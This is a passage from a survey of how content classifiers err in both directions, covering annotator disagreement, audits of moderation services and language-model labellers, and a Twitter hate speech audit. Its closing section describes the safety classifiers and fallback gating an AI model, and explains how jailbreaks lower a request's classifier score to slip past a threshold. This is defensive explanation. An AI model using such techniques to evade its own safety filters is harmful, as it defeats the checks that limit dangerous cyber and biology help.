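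A different panel could easily have reached a different verdict. If 40% of people would flag a text, three annotators chosen at random produce a positive majority 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³). The classifier's decision may then count as correct with one panel and as an error with another. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues more broadly against trying to remove disagreement from datasets. It argues that disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context, and that evaluation should account for all three.

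Annotators can also disagree without differing in values, because they misread texts, forget instructions or get tired. The Dutch annotators settled about three quarters of their initial disagreements through discussion, if the estimates from kappa are right. One of them may have overlooked a sentence or misunderstood a category, in which case the final label is better than the first votes. Or one may have given in to the other.

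Annotators sometimes disagree because they need more information. Leonardelli and colleagues found that many of their most contested tweets referred to something outside the tweet, such as an earlier message. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked a rhetorical question. A moderator who can read the whole conversation might find some of these tweets easy to judge.

Whether a comment has a correct label also depends on what the label is for. If a platform asks annotators to apply its written rule against sexist comments, those who misapply the rule are wrong, even if they are two of the three annotators. If the aim is to predict how readers will react, neither the majority's label nor the minority's is correct, and the correct answer is the share of readers who object.

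Errors on texts the annotators agreed on are much harder to excuse than errors on texts that split them. When GPT-5.6 Terra flags a comment that none of the three annotators called sexist, or an encoder misses one that all three did, no annotator agrees with the model. Flagging a comment that only one annotator called sexist is closer to a choice of threshold. Two of the Moroccan annotators called 53% to 54% of the test comments sexist, and the third called 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83% to 85% of comments but with the third on only 73%, so how much it seems to over-flag depends on which annotator's labels one uses as the standard.

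In *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Gordon argues that any decision on texts people disagree about will make some people unhappy, and that platforms should think about whom. To do that, they need to know which texts divide people and which side's judgments their classifier usually matches.

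## Controlled tests of which way classifiers err

A classifier may over-flag or under-flag because of its model, its training labels, its threshold or the test texts. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did when they gave the same Arabic comments to several models.

### Five commercial services on the same texts

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent the same English texts from four datasets to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Each dataset had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hate is mostly open in Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short posts). It is mostly implicit in SBIC and ToxiGen, as in a ToxiGen sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false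 negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% (probably 54%) |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

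The published miss rate of 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is inconsistent with its accuracy of 70.3% in the same test. With a false positive rate of 5.6% and equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, both that accuracy and the F1 score imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Google's service was the only one with a higher false positive rate than false negative rate on all four datasets. For the other four services, which rate was higher depended on the dataset, so calling them strict or lenient means little without specifying the texts. Their false positive rates were higher on HateXplain, and their false negative rates were higher on the two datasets of implicit hate. Perspective API wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sentences in ToxiGen and 42% of harmless posts in HateXplain.

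The direction of error also depended on which group a text was about. The services tended to over-flag texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also missed much implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, so both errors can affect the same group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

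Such differences could arise because the texts about one group are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or the corresponding majority. They used 25,738 pairs made from templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.3 with the majority term would score 0.54 and cross a threshold of 0.5. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score. The swaps changed the scores from OpenAI's service the least.

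Group names do not explain every false positive. Google's service had a very high false positive rate on texts about Muslims, but swapping the group names made no large difference, so other words in those texts may have triggered the flags.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. The false positives included factual descriptions of discrimination, replies to racists, and slurs that members of a group used among themselves. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. The researchers thought that 2% to 13% of each service's false positives were hateful and 7% to 12% of its misses were harmless, so some apparent errors were labeling errors.

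The design has several limits. The services return scores for several categories, and the researchers used the highest relevant score, which produces more flags than any single category would. They also kept only texts whose label at least three annotators agreed on, which excluded many of the contested texts on which classifiers do worst.

The results may also be out of date, because a service can change without notice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective API. The new scores moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

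### Changing the definition of harm

Herrmann and colleagues varied the labels instead. They took 2,030 memes, each an image with text, from a dataset with a single label for hatefulness. They labelled separately whether each meme had a rude tone and whether its content was intolerant, for example prejudiced or calling for violence. They found that 13% of the memes were rude but not intolerant and 6% were intolerant but not rude.

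The researchers trained two open models, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to detect hateful memes using the old labels and intolerant memes using the new ones. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without extra training.

| Model | Class sought | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Hateful | 1% | 75% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA | Intolerant | 9% | 52% | 0.42 |
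| Qwen | Hateful | 4% | 58% | 0.54 |
| Qwen | Intolerant | 9% | 36% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 22% | 17% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 21% | 16% | −0.05 |

The gap (false negative rate minus false positive rate) is 1 for a classifier that flags nothing and −1 for one that flags everything. Lowering the threshold moves the gap from 1 towards −1, so even a bad classifier can have a gap close to zero at some threshold. Tossing a coin for each meme misses half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones, so the gap is zero.

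The sum of the false positive and false negative rates shows how well a classifier separates the classes. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that guesses at random, however many texts it flags. With the new labels, the sum fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for LLaVA and from 0.62 to 0.45 for Qwen, so both models separated the classes better. Their errors were also less skewed towards misses. GPT-5.1 had the lowest sums, 0.39 and 0.37.

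As the gap narrowed, LLaVA's false positive rate rose from about 1% to 9%. If these rates held on a platform where 1% of memes are harmful, then out of 100,000 memes, LLaVA would catch 480 harmful ones instead of 250, but it would wrongly flag about 8,900 harmless ones instead of 1,000. That is about 34 more false positives for each additional harmful meme caught.

The training labels and the test labels changed together in this comparison, so the results might differ simply because intolerance is easier to detect than hatefulness. In the same experiment, the researchers also trained LLaVA on the new labels and tested it on the old ones. Its accuracy was still 73%, but its F1 score, averaged over both classes and weighted by their size, rose from 0.67 to 0.71. With 35% of memes hateful, those figures imply that it missed somewhere near 55% of the hateful memes, down from 75%, and wrongly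 flagged about 12% of the others. The new training labels therefore changed the balance between missed and wrongly flagged memes, even when judged by the old labels.

The result for Qwen is less certain. Its error rates for intolerance imply an accuracy of about 81%, which matches the version trained on the old and new labels together. The version trained only on the new labels reached 76%. Some of the improvement from 0.54 to 0.28 may therefore come from the additional labels. The test set also had only 407 memes, about 140 of them hateful.

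The old labels also covered some kinds of intolerance much better than others. They marked 92% of racist memes as hateful, but only 35% of politically intolerant ones, such as calls to eliminate political opponents. If a model learns not to flag the rest of the politically intolerant memes, it makes many errors under the new labels that count as correct answers under the old ones.

### Negatives that look like positives

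The false positive rate also depends on which negatives are in the test. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) studied classifiers that flag fallacies, which are faulty arguments that often resemble sound ones. For example, citing a talk-show host on climate change is a fallacy, although it has the same form as citing a climatologist, which is a valid appeal to an expert.

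A matched negative is a valid argument that shares its form with a fallacy. Two annotators looked for such arguments among 183 negatives from four fallacy benchmarks and found only 3. The rest were mostly valid arguments of other forms, or not arguments at all. A classifier can classify most of these correctly even if it can't tell a good appeal to an expert from a bad one.

Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write matched negatives. For each fallacy in CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of news comments, it wrote a new valid argument with the same topic and form and a similar length. A second language model removed arguments that had drifted from the intended form or conclusion, leaving 655. The researchers then tested a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and trained on CoCoLoFa.

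The classifier flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own negatives and 58.9% of the new, matched ones. Some of the new arguments might have been fallacies, so three people checked 56 of them without seeing the classifier's output. They confirmed 53 as valid, and the classifier had flagged 30 of those (56.6%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 70%. The classifier's accuracy of about 81% implies that it missed roughly 15% of the fallacies.

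A reported false positive rate is an average over different kinds of negatives. If a classifier wrongly flags 57% of matched negatives and 16% of the others, and matched negatives make up a share s of all negatives in the test, its false positive rate is

0.57s + 0.16(1 − s).

At s = 2%, this is 17%. At s = 50%, it is 37%, although the classifier is the same.

The generated arguments might have been hard to classify because of something other than their form, such as their polished style. As a control, the researchers had the same language model write a second argument for each fallacy, on the same topic but in a different form. The classifier gave these controls the name of the original fallacy 0.4% of the time and the name of the fallacy matching their actual form 85.9% of the time. It gave the original fallacy's name to matched negatives 40.9 percentage points more often than to the controls.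 Style cannot explain this difference, because the same language model wrote both sets. The classifier had learned to recognize the form of an argument, but not to judge whether the argument was sound.

The pattern also appeared in arguments that people had written. The annotators confirmed 13 matched negatives in the original benchmarks, and the classifier flagged 7 of them. It also flagged 21 of 110 valid arguments of other forms. These samples are too small to give reliable rates.

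Larger language models did better on matched negatives in some tests, though the result depended on the question. The researchers first asked them to name the type of fallacy, if there was one:

| Detector | Benchmark's own negatives flagged | Matched negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

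When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three language models flagged matched negatives less often than the benchmark's own negatives. The difference was 8 percentage points for Sonnet and 33 for Haiku. Asking for the type of fallacy may push a model to name the one an argument most resembles.

Classifiers for cognitive distortions could have the same weakness. Someone who gets no reply from a friend and infers that the friend is angry may be jumping to a conclusion, but not if the friend said so yesterday. A classifier that had learned only to look for a missing reply followed by a gloomy inference would flag both cases. Posts about homework or football would not expose this error, so the test set would need posts whose gloomy conclusions are justified. Those are harder to collect than valid arguments, because the justification often lies in facts that the writer leaves out.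 Singh and colleagues did not test distortion classifiers, so how often those classifiers make this error is still unknown.

### Language models as annotators

Survey respondents often give answers that sound respectable instead of true ones, which is called social-desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) examined whether language models show a similar bias when they label tweets. A model might label too few tweets hateful because the label is unpleasant, or too many because withholding it could seem permissive.

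Three open models of similar size labelled the same 500 tweets for hate speech and the same 860 for offensive language. Kotte reports a false benign rate (the false negative rate) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate).

| Model | Hate speech: false benign rate | Hate speech: false alarm rate | Offensive language: false benign rate | Offensive language: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
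| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless tweets and missed very few hateful ones, a pattern Kotte calls overcorrection. Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets, which Kotte calls leniency. The same model can err in different directions on different tasks. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had higher miss rates than false alarm rates.

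Social scientists often use such labels to estimate how common hate speech is. According to the reference labels, 215 of the 500 tweets, or 43%, were hateful. Mistral labelled 75.2% of the tweets hateful and Qwen2.5 labelled 70.6%. Zephyr's share was exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285.

This kind of agreement disappears when prevalence changes, because the errors cancel only when there are as many misses as false positives. If only 10% of tweets were hateful and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 68.4% of those and 23.9% of the rest, or about 28% of all tweets. A researcher who trusted the model because of its perfect estimate on the first set would overestimate hate speech almost threefold. Someone who had measured both error rates could calculate the true 10% from the 28%.

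The wording of the prompt also changed the errors. Letting Zephyr reason briefly before answering cut its miss rate on hate speech from 31.6% to 20.2%, but its prevalence estimate, which had appeared perfect, rose to 47%, which was too high. Telling the models to care about safety and fairness did not reliably help. On 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it, the three models labeled only 28% to 44% as opposed with the basic prompt and labeled too many as neutral.

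These results are consistent with social-desirability bias, but they do not show that it is the cause. The models differ in their training data and methods, and a model may also over-flag because it uses a broader definition of hate than the annotators did. All three models are small and were old when the audit appeared, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

### Ability or threshold?

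A high miss rate can mean that a model cannot recognize the harmful texts, or that it can but its threshold is too high. Mazzoni and Failla give an example in their tests of Jev and Laya on 14,123 HateXplain posts, about 42% of them offensive. They asked each model to label posts "offensive" or "not offensive". In a separate test, they asked for the probability that a post was offensive and flagged posts scored above 0.5. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

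| Model and question | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, choice of label | 72.3% | 6.1% | about 2% | 59.6% |
| Laya, probability | 48.5% | 70.1% | about 54% | 56.1% |
| Jev, choice of label | 51.2% | 90.7% | about 63% | 59.8% |

When choosing a label, Laya missed 94% of the offensive posts and Jev missed 9%, but their accuracy was almost the same. Laya's recall rose from 6% to 70% when the question changed, so the initial figure mostly reflects how readily it chose the offensive label.

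Laya also separated the two classes poorly. When it gave probabilities, the area under its ROC curve was 0.604, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, that area would imply recall of about 4% at a false positive rate of 2%, and about 68% at a rate of 54%. Both results in the table are close to these figures, so they could come from one weak classifier at two thresholds. On the same assumption, no threshold could bring both of Laya's error rates below about 43%, or both of Jev's below about 32%, given Jev's area of 0.749.

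This calculation is rough because changing the question can also change how a model ranks texts. On posts from the social network Bluesky, Laya's area was 0.521 when asked for a label and 0.658 when asked for a probability. The cleanest test compares recall at the same false positive rate, using scores from the same question.

A classifier's F1 score depends on both its threshold and its ability to tell the two classes apart, so the score can rise even when that ability falls. When Mazzoni and Failla added five similar labeled posts to each request for a probability, Laya's F1 score on HateXplain rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but the area under its ROC curve fell to 0.515. With the added posts, Laya flagged 97.4% of all posts. Flagging every post would give an F1 score of about 59%.

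On ToxiGen, Perspective API missed 75% of hateful sentences, but the area under its ROC curve was 0.829. If its scores followed bell curves, a lower threshold could bring both error rates to about 25%. Google's service had an area of only 0.522 on HateXplain, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so changing its threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other. Customers need this information to set a threshold, but of the five commercial services, only Perspective API offered detailed guidance.

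Lowering the threshold does not always help Perspective API either. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, cited by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, its F1 score for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Other services limit how far users can lower the threshold. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports that AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch, flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting.

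### What benchmarks cannot show

None of these tests can show how a classifier performs at real prevalence. Amazon's service had the best result in the commercial comparison, with false positive and false negative rates of about 8% each on Civil Comments, but at a prevalence of 0.29% those rates would give a precision of about 3%.

Even that estimate assumes that the error rates would be the same on a platform as in the benchmark. Most texts on a platform have nothing to do with hate, and a classifier may wrongly flag a far smaller share of them than of the harmless texts in a benchmark, which often mention the same groups or use the same insults as hateful ones. Real hateful texts may also be harder or easier to recognize than those in the benchmark. Measuring precision therefore requires a representative sample of posts. In one study of tweets, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech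 Moderation* (2026), precision stayed low even when models flagged only the tweets with the highest scores.

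## An audit of hate speech detection on a representative day of Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* draws on all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter, now called X, in the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022. Each was collected about ten minutes after it appeared. The study used random samples of these tweets to measure how common hate speech was, how much of it later disappeared and how well classifiers could have found it.

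### The sample and its labels

The researchers sampled tweets for eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). For each of these 12 groups, they took 30,000 original tweets at random and 15,000 more from a sample that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000.

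Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral from its text alone. Following Twitter's rules at the time, they counted a tweet as hateful if it incited violence against a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, or directly attacked one. They counted abuse and profanity not aimed at such a group as offensive, and the hate speech rules allowed these tweets. An average batch of 2,500 tweets would have contained only about seven hateful ones, so the researchers hid four known positives, two of them hate speech, in each batch to keep the annotators alert. They sent the batch back if an annotator missed any of the four.

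Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.50. The study's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. Of 423 hateful tweets grouped by number of votes, 103 had three votes for "hateful", 151 had two and 169 had only one. Those 169 tweets (40%) had no majority for "hateful", so their final label must have come from a discussion or from the first author. The first author did not review tweets that no annotator had called hateful, so the labels probably miss some hate.

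### How much hate there was and how much disappeared

Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful and 60 (0.025%) were violent hate, such as calls to kill members of a group. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. These rates imply about 225,000 hateful tweets in a day across the eight languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

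These figures depend on the definition of hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day by several of the same researchers, found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful. Its count included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which Twitter's rules did not cover.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets with similar features, and the confidence interval (−0.4 to 5.6) includes zero.

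Twitter may have removed far fewer than 20.4% of the hateful tweets, because some users delete their own. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed 8.6%. Either Twitter or the author deleted the other 11.8% individually. Twitter may also have suspended users for something else they posted, since it suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the others.

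The clearest cases of hate disappeared about as often as the others. The share that disappeared was 21.3% for hateful tweets with one vote from the annotators, 22.5% for those with two and 20.4% for those with three. Violent hate disappeared no more often than other hate, and popular hateful tweets no more often than obscure ones. With so few hateful tweets, the researchers could have detected only large differences.

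Twitter might also have removed some tweets in the ten minutes before collection. To check, the researchers searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. Only 5 of the 90 matches were real calls for violence. Those five show that Twitter did not block every such tweet immediately, but they don't show how many it blocked. The search also shows that keywords can be poor classifiers, since even phrases this extreme had a precision of about 6%.

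### Why no threshold gave both high precision and high recall

The researchers tested the most popular open models for each language and Perspective API's score for attacks on identity groups. Perspective API performed best in all eight languages. At every threshold, it either missed much of the hate or flagged more harmless tweets than hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues had found the same with their broader definition. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any of their twelve samples.

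Neither paper lists precision and recall at particular thresholds, but both can be calculated because the papers report what share of hateful tweets is among the highest-scoring tweets. If a classifier flags a share S of all tweets and finds a share R of the hateful ones, its precision is R × prevalence / S. The table uses average prevalence, so its results are approximate. The first and last rows use Tonneau and colleagues' results for most languages and countries, and the middle row uses results from the later audit.

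| Tweets flagged | Prevalence of hate | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.7% | 20–40% | 14–28% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Top 3.2% | 0.29% | 50% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Top 10% | 0.7% | 70–90% | 5–6% | 9.4–9.6% |

Because hate speech is so rare, even the middle row's false positive rate of 3.1% produces about 3,055 wrong flags for every 145 correct ones.

GPT-5.1, which received a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, also found much of the hate speech but with very low precision. It gave each tweet a yes or a no instead of a score, so there was no threshold to raise. Its prompt included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech, which may be broader than the direct attacks the annotators were looking for. A narrower prompt might have produced fewer false positives.

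The models scored much higher on benchmarks than on the random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Across models and languages, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. This comparison exaggerates how much worse the models were at recognizing hate in the random tweets, because average precision falls when hateful texts are rarer, even if a model is equally good at ranking them above other texts.

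### What the classifiers mistook for hate

The most common false positives were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group. On average, they made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Such tweets share insults and swear words with hate speech and are much more common. In *HateDay*, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Suppose there are ten offensive tweets for every hateful one, and a classifier flags 80% of the hateful tweets, 20% of the offensive ones and no neutral ones. For every 100 hateful tweets, it correctly flags 80 tweets and wrongly flags 200, so its precision is 29%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hateful and offensive texts, the same classifier's precision would be 80%.

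Tonneau and colleagues read the neutral tweets with the highest scores and found several other causes of error. Many of the tweets mentioned hate without expressing it, such as one asking which political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some differed from a hateful statement by only a few letters, like a complaint about emigration that would have been hateful if it had been about immigration. Others were replies such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which might be hateful in the context of the conversation, but neither the model nor the annotators had that context. The researchers did not count how many errors were in each group.

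Among the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores, hate against political groups was overrepresented in ten of the twelve samples, and hate based on gender in seven. Hate based on religion or race was usually underrepresented. Annotators had also disagreed on an unusually large share of these misses.

One likely reason is that academic training datasets concentrate on different targets from those people actually attack. Models did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only twelve languages and countries, but it would explain why models did poorly in English, the language with the most data.

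### Why the same scores work for triage

A classifier with a precision of 4.5% is too imprecise to delete tweets automatically, but it can save reviewers a lot of time. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A team that read those 3,200 tweets out of every 100,000 would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in 22. In 3,200 random tweets, it would find about nine.

Average precision shows the same contrast. Scores assigned at random would have an average precision equal to the prevalence of hate speech, which is 0.19% for English. Perspective API's average precision in English was 11%, which is low for a classifier but 57 times chance. In Turkish, it was only about four times chance.

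In triage, a false positive costs only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, provided that the reviewer makes the right decision.

### A simulated review team

The researchers simulated triage to estimate how many reviewers Twitter would have needed. The simulation has four steps:

1. The best classifier for each language gives every tweet a score h between 0 and 1.
2. The system multiplies that score by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a score of 0.3 and 20 interactions (0.91) therefore comes before one with a score of 0.9 and a single interaction (0.62).
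3. Reviewers read as many tweets as they can, starting at the top. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read every tweet, so 1,000 reviewers can cover about 267,000 tweets a day. That is roughly 0.5% of the English tweets posted that day.
4. Twitter removes every hateful tweet that the reviewers reach. The main result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that these tweets account for, which stands in for exposure because the researchers had no data on views.

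To estimate actual staffing, the researchers took the number of moderators that X reported for each language in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. At that staffing level, reviewers would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with reported numbers. They would reduce exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

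Preventing 80% of exposure would require many more people in some languages than in others:

| Content | Yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of global revenue (UK Online Safety Act) |
| German | about $21 million | €50 million, or about $52.5 million (Germany's Network Enforcement Act) |
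| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million | 10% of global revenue (UK Online Safety Act) |

At the wages assumed, the eight languages would need 21,665 reviewers at work each day, including about 1,100 for English and about 470 for German. More than 90% of the reviewers would work in the other six languages. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the cost because the classifiers rank hate poorly in those languages.

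Preventing exposure to hateful tweets is cheaper than finding all of them because few attract attention. Two thirds had no interactions in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement. Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 16.6% of Twitter's revenue.

This saving comes with less protection for people targeted in tweets that few others see. A tweet without early interactions gets a priority of zero, however hateful it is, because log(1 + 0) is 0. A threat that only its target reads would go to the end of the queue, even though it may do more harm than a slur that thousands of people scroll past.

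### Resources or technical limits?

The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The evidence for this is fairly good in English and German but much weaker in Arabic and Turkish, where a technical limit is the reason so many reviewers are needed. A better classifier would put more hate near the top of the list, so the same team could prevent more exposure.

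The comparison with scams is also inconclusive. Twitter removed scams and adult content mostly by suspending accounts, and accounts that post scams often behave like bots, which may make them easier to find than people who post one hateful tweet. When the researchers accounted for differences between accounts, including signs of automation, the gap between scams and neutral tweets shrank by about a quarter. Most of the gap remained, so Twitter could enforce some rules far more often than its rule against hate, but those rules may still be easier to enforce.

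The cost estimates assume wages of $20 an hour for English and less in countries with lower prices, such as $4.53 for Arabic. They leave out management, training and equipment. Even if these doubled the cost, the English total would be only 2.6% of revenue. The German total would be about $41 million, still below the maximum fine, but the upper end of its confidence interval would rise from $30 million to $60 million, above the maximum.

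A company would pay reviewers every year but might never pay the maximum fine. If it cared only about money, it would hire reviewers for English only if they cut the yearly chance of that fine by at least 13 percentage points (1.3 / 10). For German, the figure is 39 points. Germany's law was already in force when the tweets were posted in 2022, yet only 12 of the 74 hateful German tweets had disappeared five months later.

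The simulation assumes that reviewers recognize every hateful tweet they read, although trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Suppose instead that each reviewer recognizes 70% of hateful tweets, mistakes 10% of harmless ones for hateful, and makes errors independently of the others. If three reviewers vote on the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets in every 100,000, they remove about 114 hateful tweets and 86 harmless ones. A single reviewer would remove about 102 hateful tweets and 306 harmless ones. Using one reviewer per tweet cuts the cost for English from 1.3% to 0.4% of revenue, but in this example most removals would be wrong. Real reviewers would probably share many errors, so voting would help less than this.

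The simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that same engagement as prevented, although it happened before a reviewer saw the tweet. The estimates therefore hold only if later engagement goes to the same tweets in similar proportions. If some hateful tweets spread hours later, reviewers would prevent less exposure than estimated.

**Choices in the model.** The estimated cost of preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages rose from 2.9% of revenue in an earlier version of the paper to 7.9% in the revised one, while the cost of reviewing 80% of hateful tweets fell from 60.6% to 16.6%. The researchers had changed the ranking formula and the wages, among other things. Such large shifts in the estimates suggest that the confidence intervals, which reflect only the sampling of tweets, greatly understate the uncertainty.

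The tweets date from shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the check for removals came after the sale. Accounts that the new owners reinstated barely affect the results, since they had posted only 69 of the sampled tweets, none of them hateful. The staffing figures are a bigger problem because they come from 2023, after large job cuts. Twitter could probably have prevented more than 24.5% of exposure when the tweets appeared. The classifiers are also dated, and better models would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Platforms can also use private data that outside researchers lack, such as user reports and whole conversations.

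Other estimates also suggest that platforms remove little hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* cites a study of English tweets from 2020, in which 3.6% of the hateful tweets were gone after a month, and leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. These figures cover different periods and are based on different definitions, so they support the general finding more than the exact rate.

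Repeating the audit today would be hard, because platforms now give researchers much less data. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, studied posts from X and five other platforms in March and April 2025. They measured false and misleading claims, so their results don't test the audit's findings on hate speech. Only LinkedIn gave them random samples. On the other platforms, they had to find posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language, and they found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty to the estimates than the sampling of posts did.

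## Filters that act without review: AI models and social platforms

The Twitter audit assumed that people would read every flagged tweet before the platform acted. But many filters act within seconds, without human review, so the threshold directly determines what happens to the user. Two companies have publicly moved such a threshold. Anthropic released an AI model in June 2026 with filters deliberately set to flag too much, and then narrowed them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided in January 2025 to remove less.

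### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model, on June 9, 2026. A small group of vetted organizations received the same model with some of its filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The company believed the model could help attackers break into computer systems or do dangerous biological research. It therefore gave Fable 5 classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one).

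Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain to developers what a flag does:

1. A classifier flags the request, either before Fable 5 has written anything or partway through its answer.
2. Fable 5 stops, and the system passes the request to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had already written part of an answer, the weaker model continues from there.
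3. Later messages in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model.

Anthropic calls this a fallback. In its apps, users see a notice and can switch back to Fable 5, but the flagged text may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback with text that somebody else wrote. Developers who build products on Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they set up the fallback themselves.

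### Why Anthropic accepted so many false positives

Anthropic launched Fable 5 before its filters were precise, with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. A single miss in biology could also be catastrophic, while a false positive sends someone to a less capable model. When a miss is so much more harmful than a false positive, the threshold should be very low.

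Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that the company knowingly flags even though they are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model or its filters. Suppose a dangerous request scores 0.6 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.4. The disguised request would get past a threshold of 0.5, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 would still flag it. At the lower threshold, a jailbreak that takes 0.2 off the score works only for requests that originally scored below 0.5, which are less likely to be dangerous.

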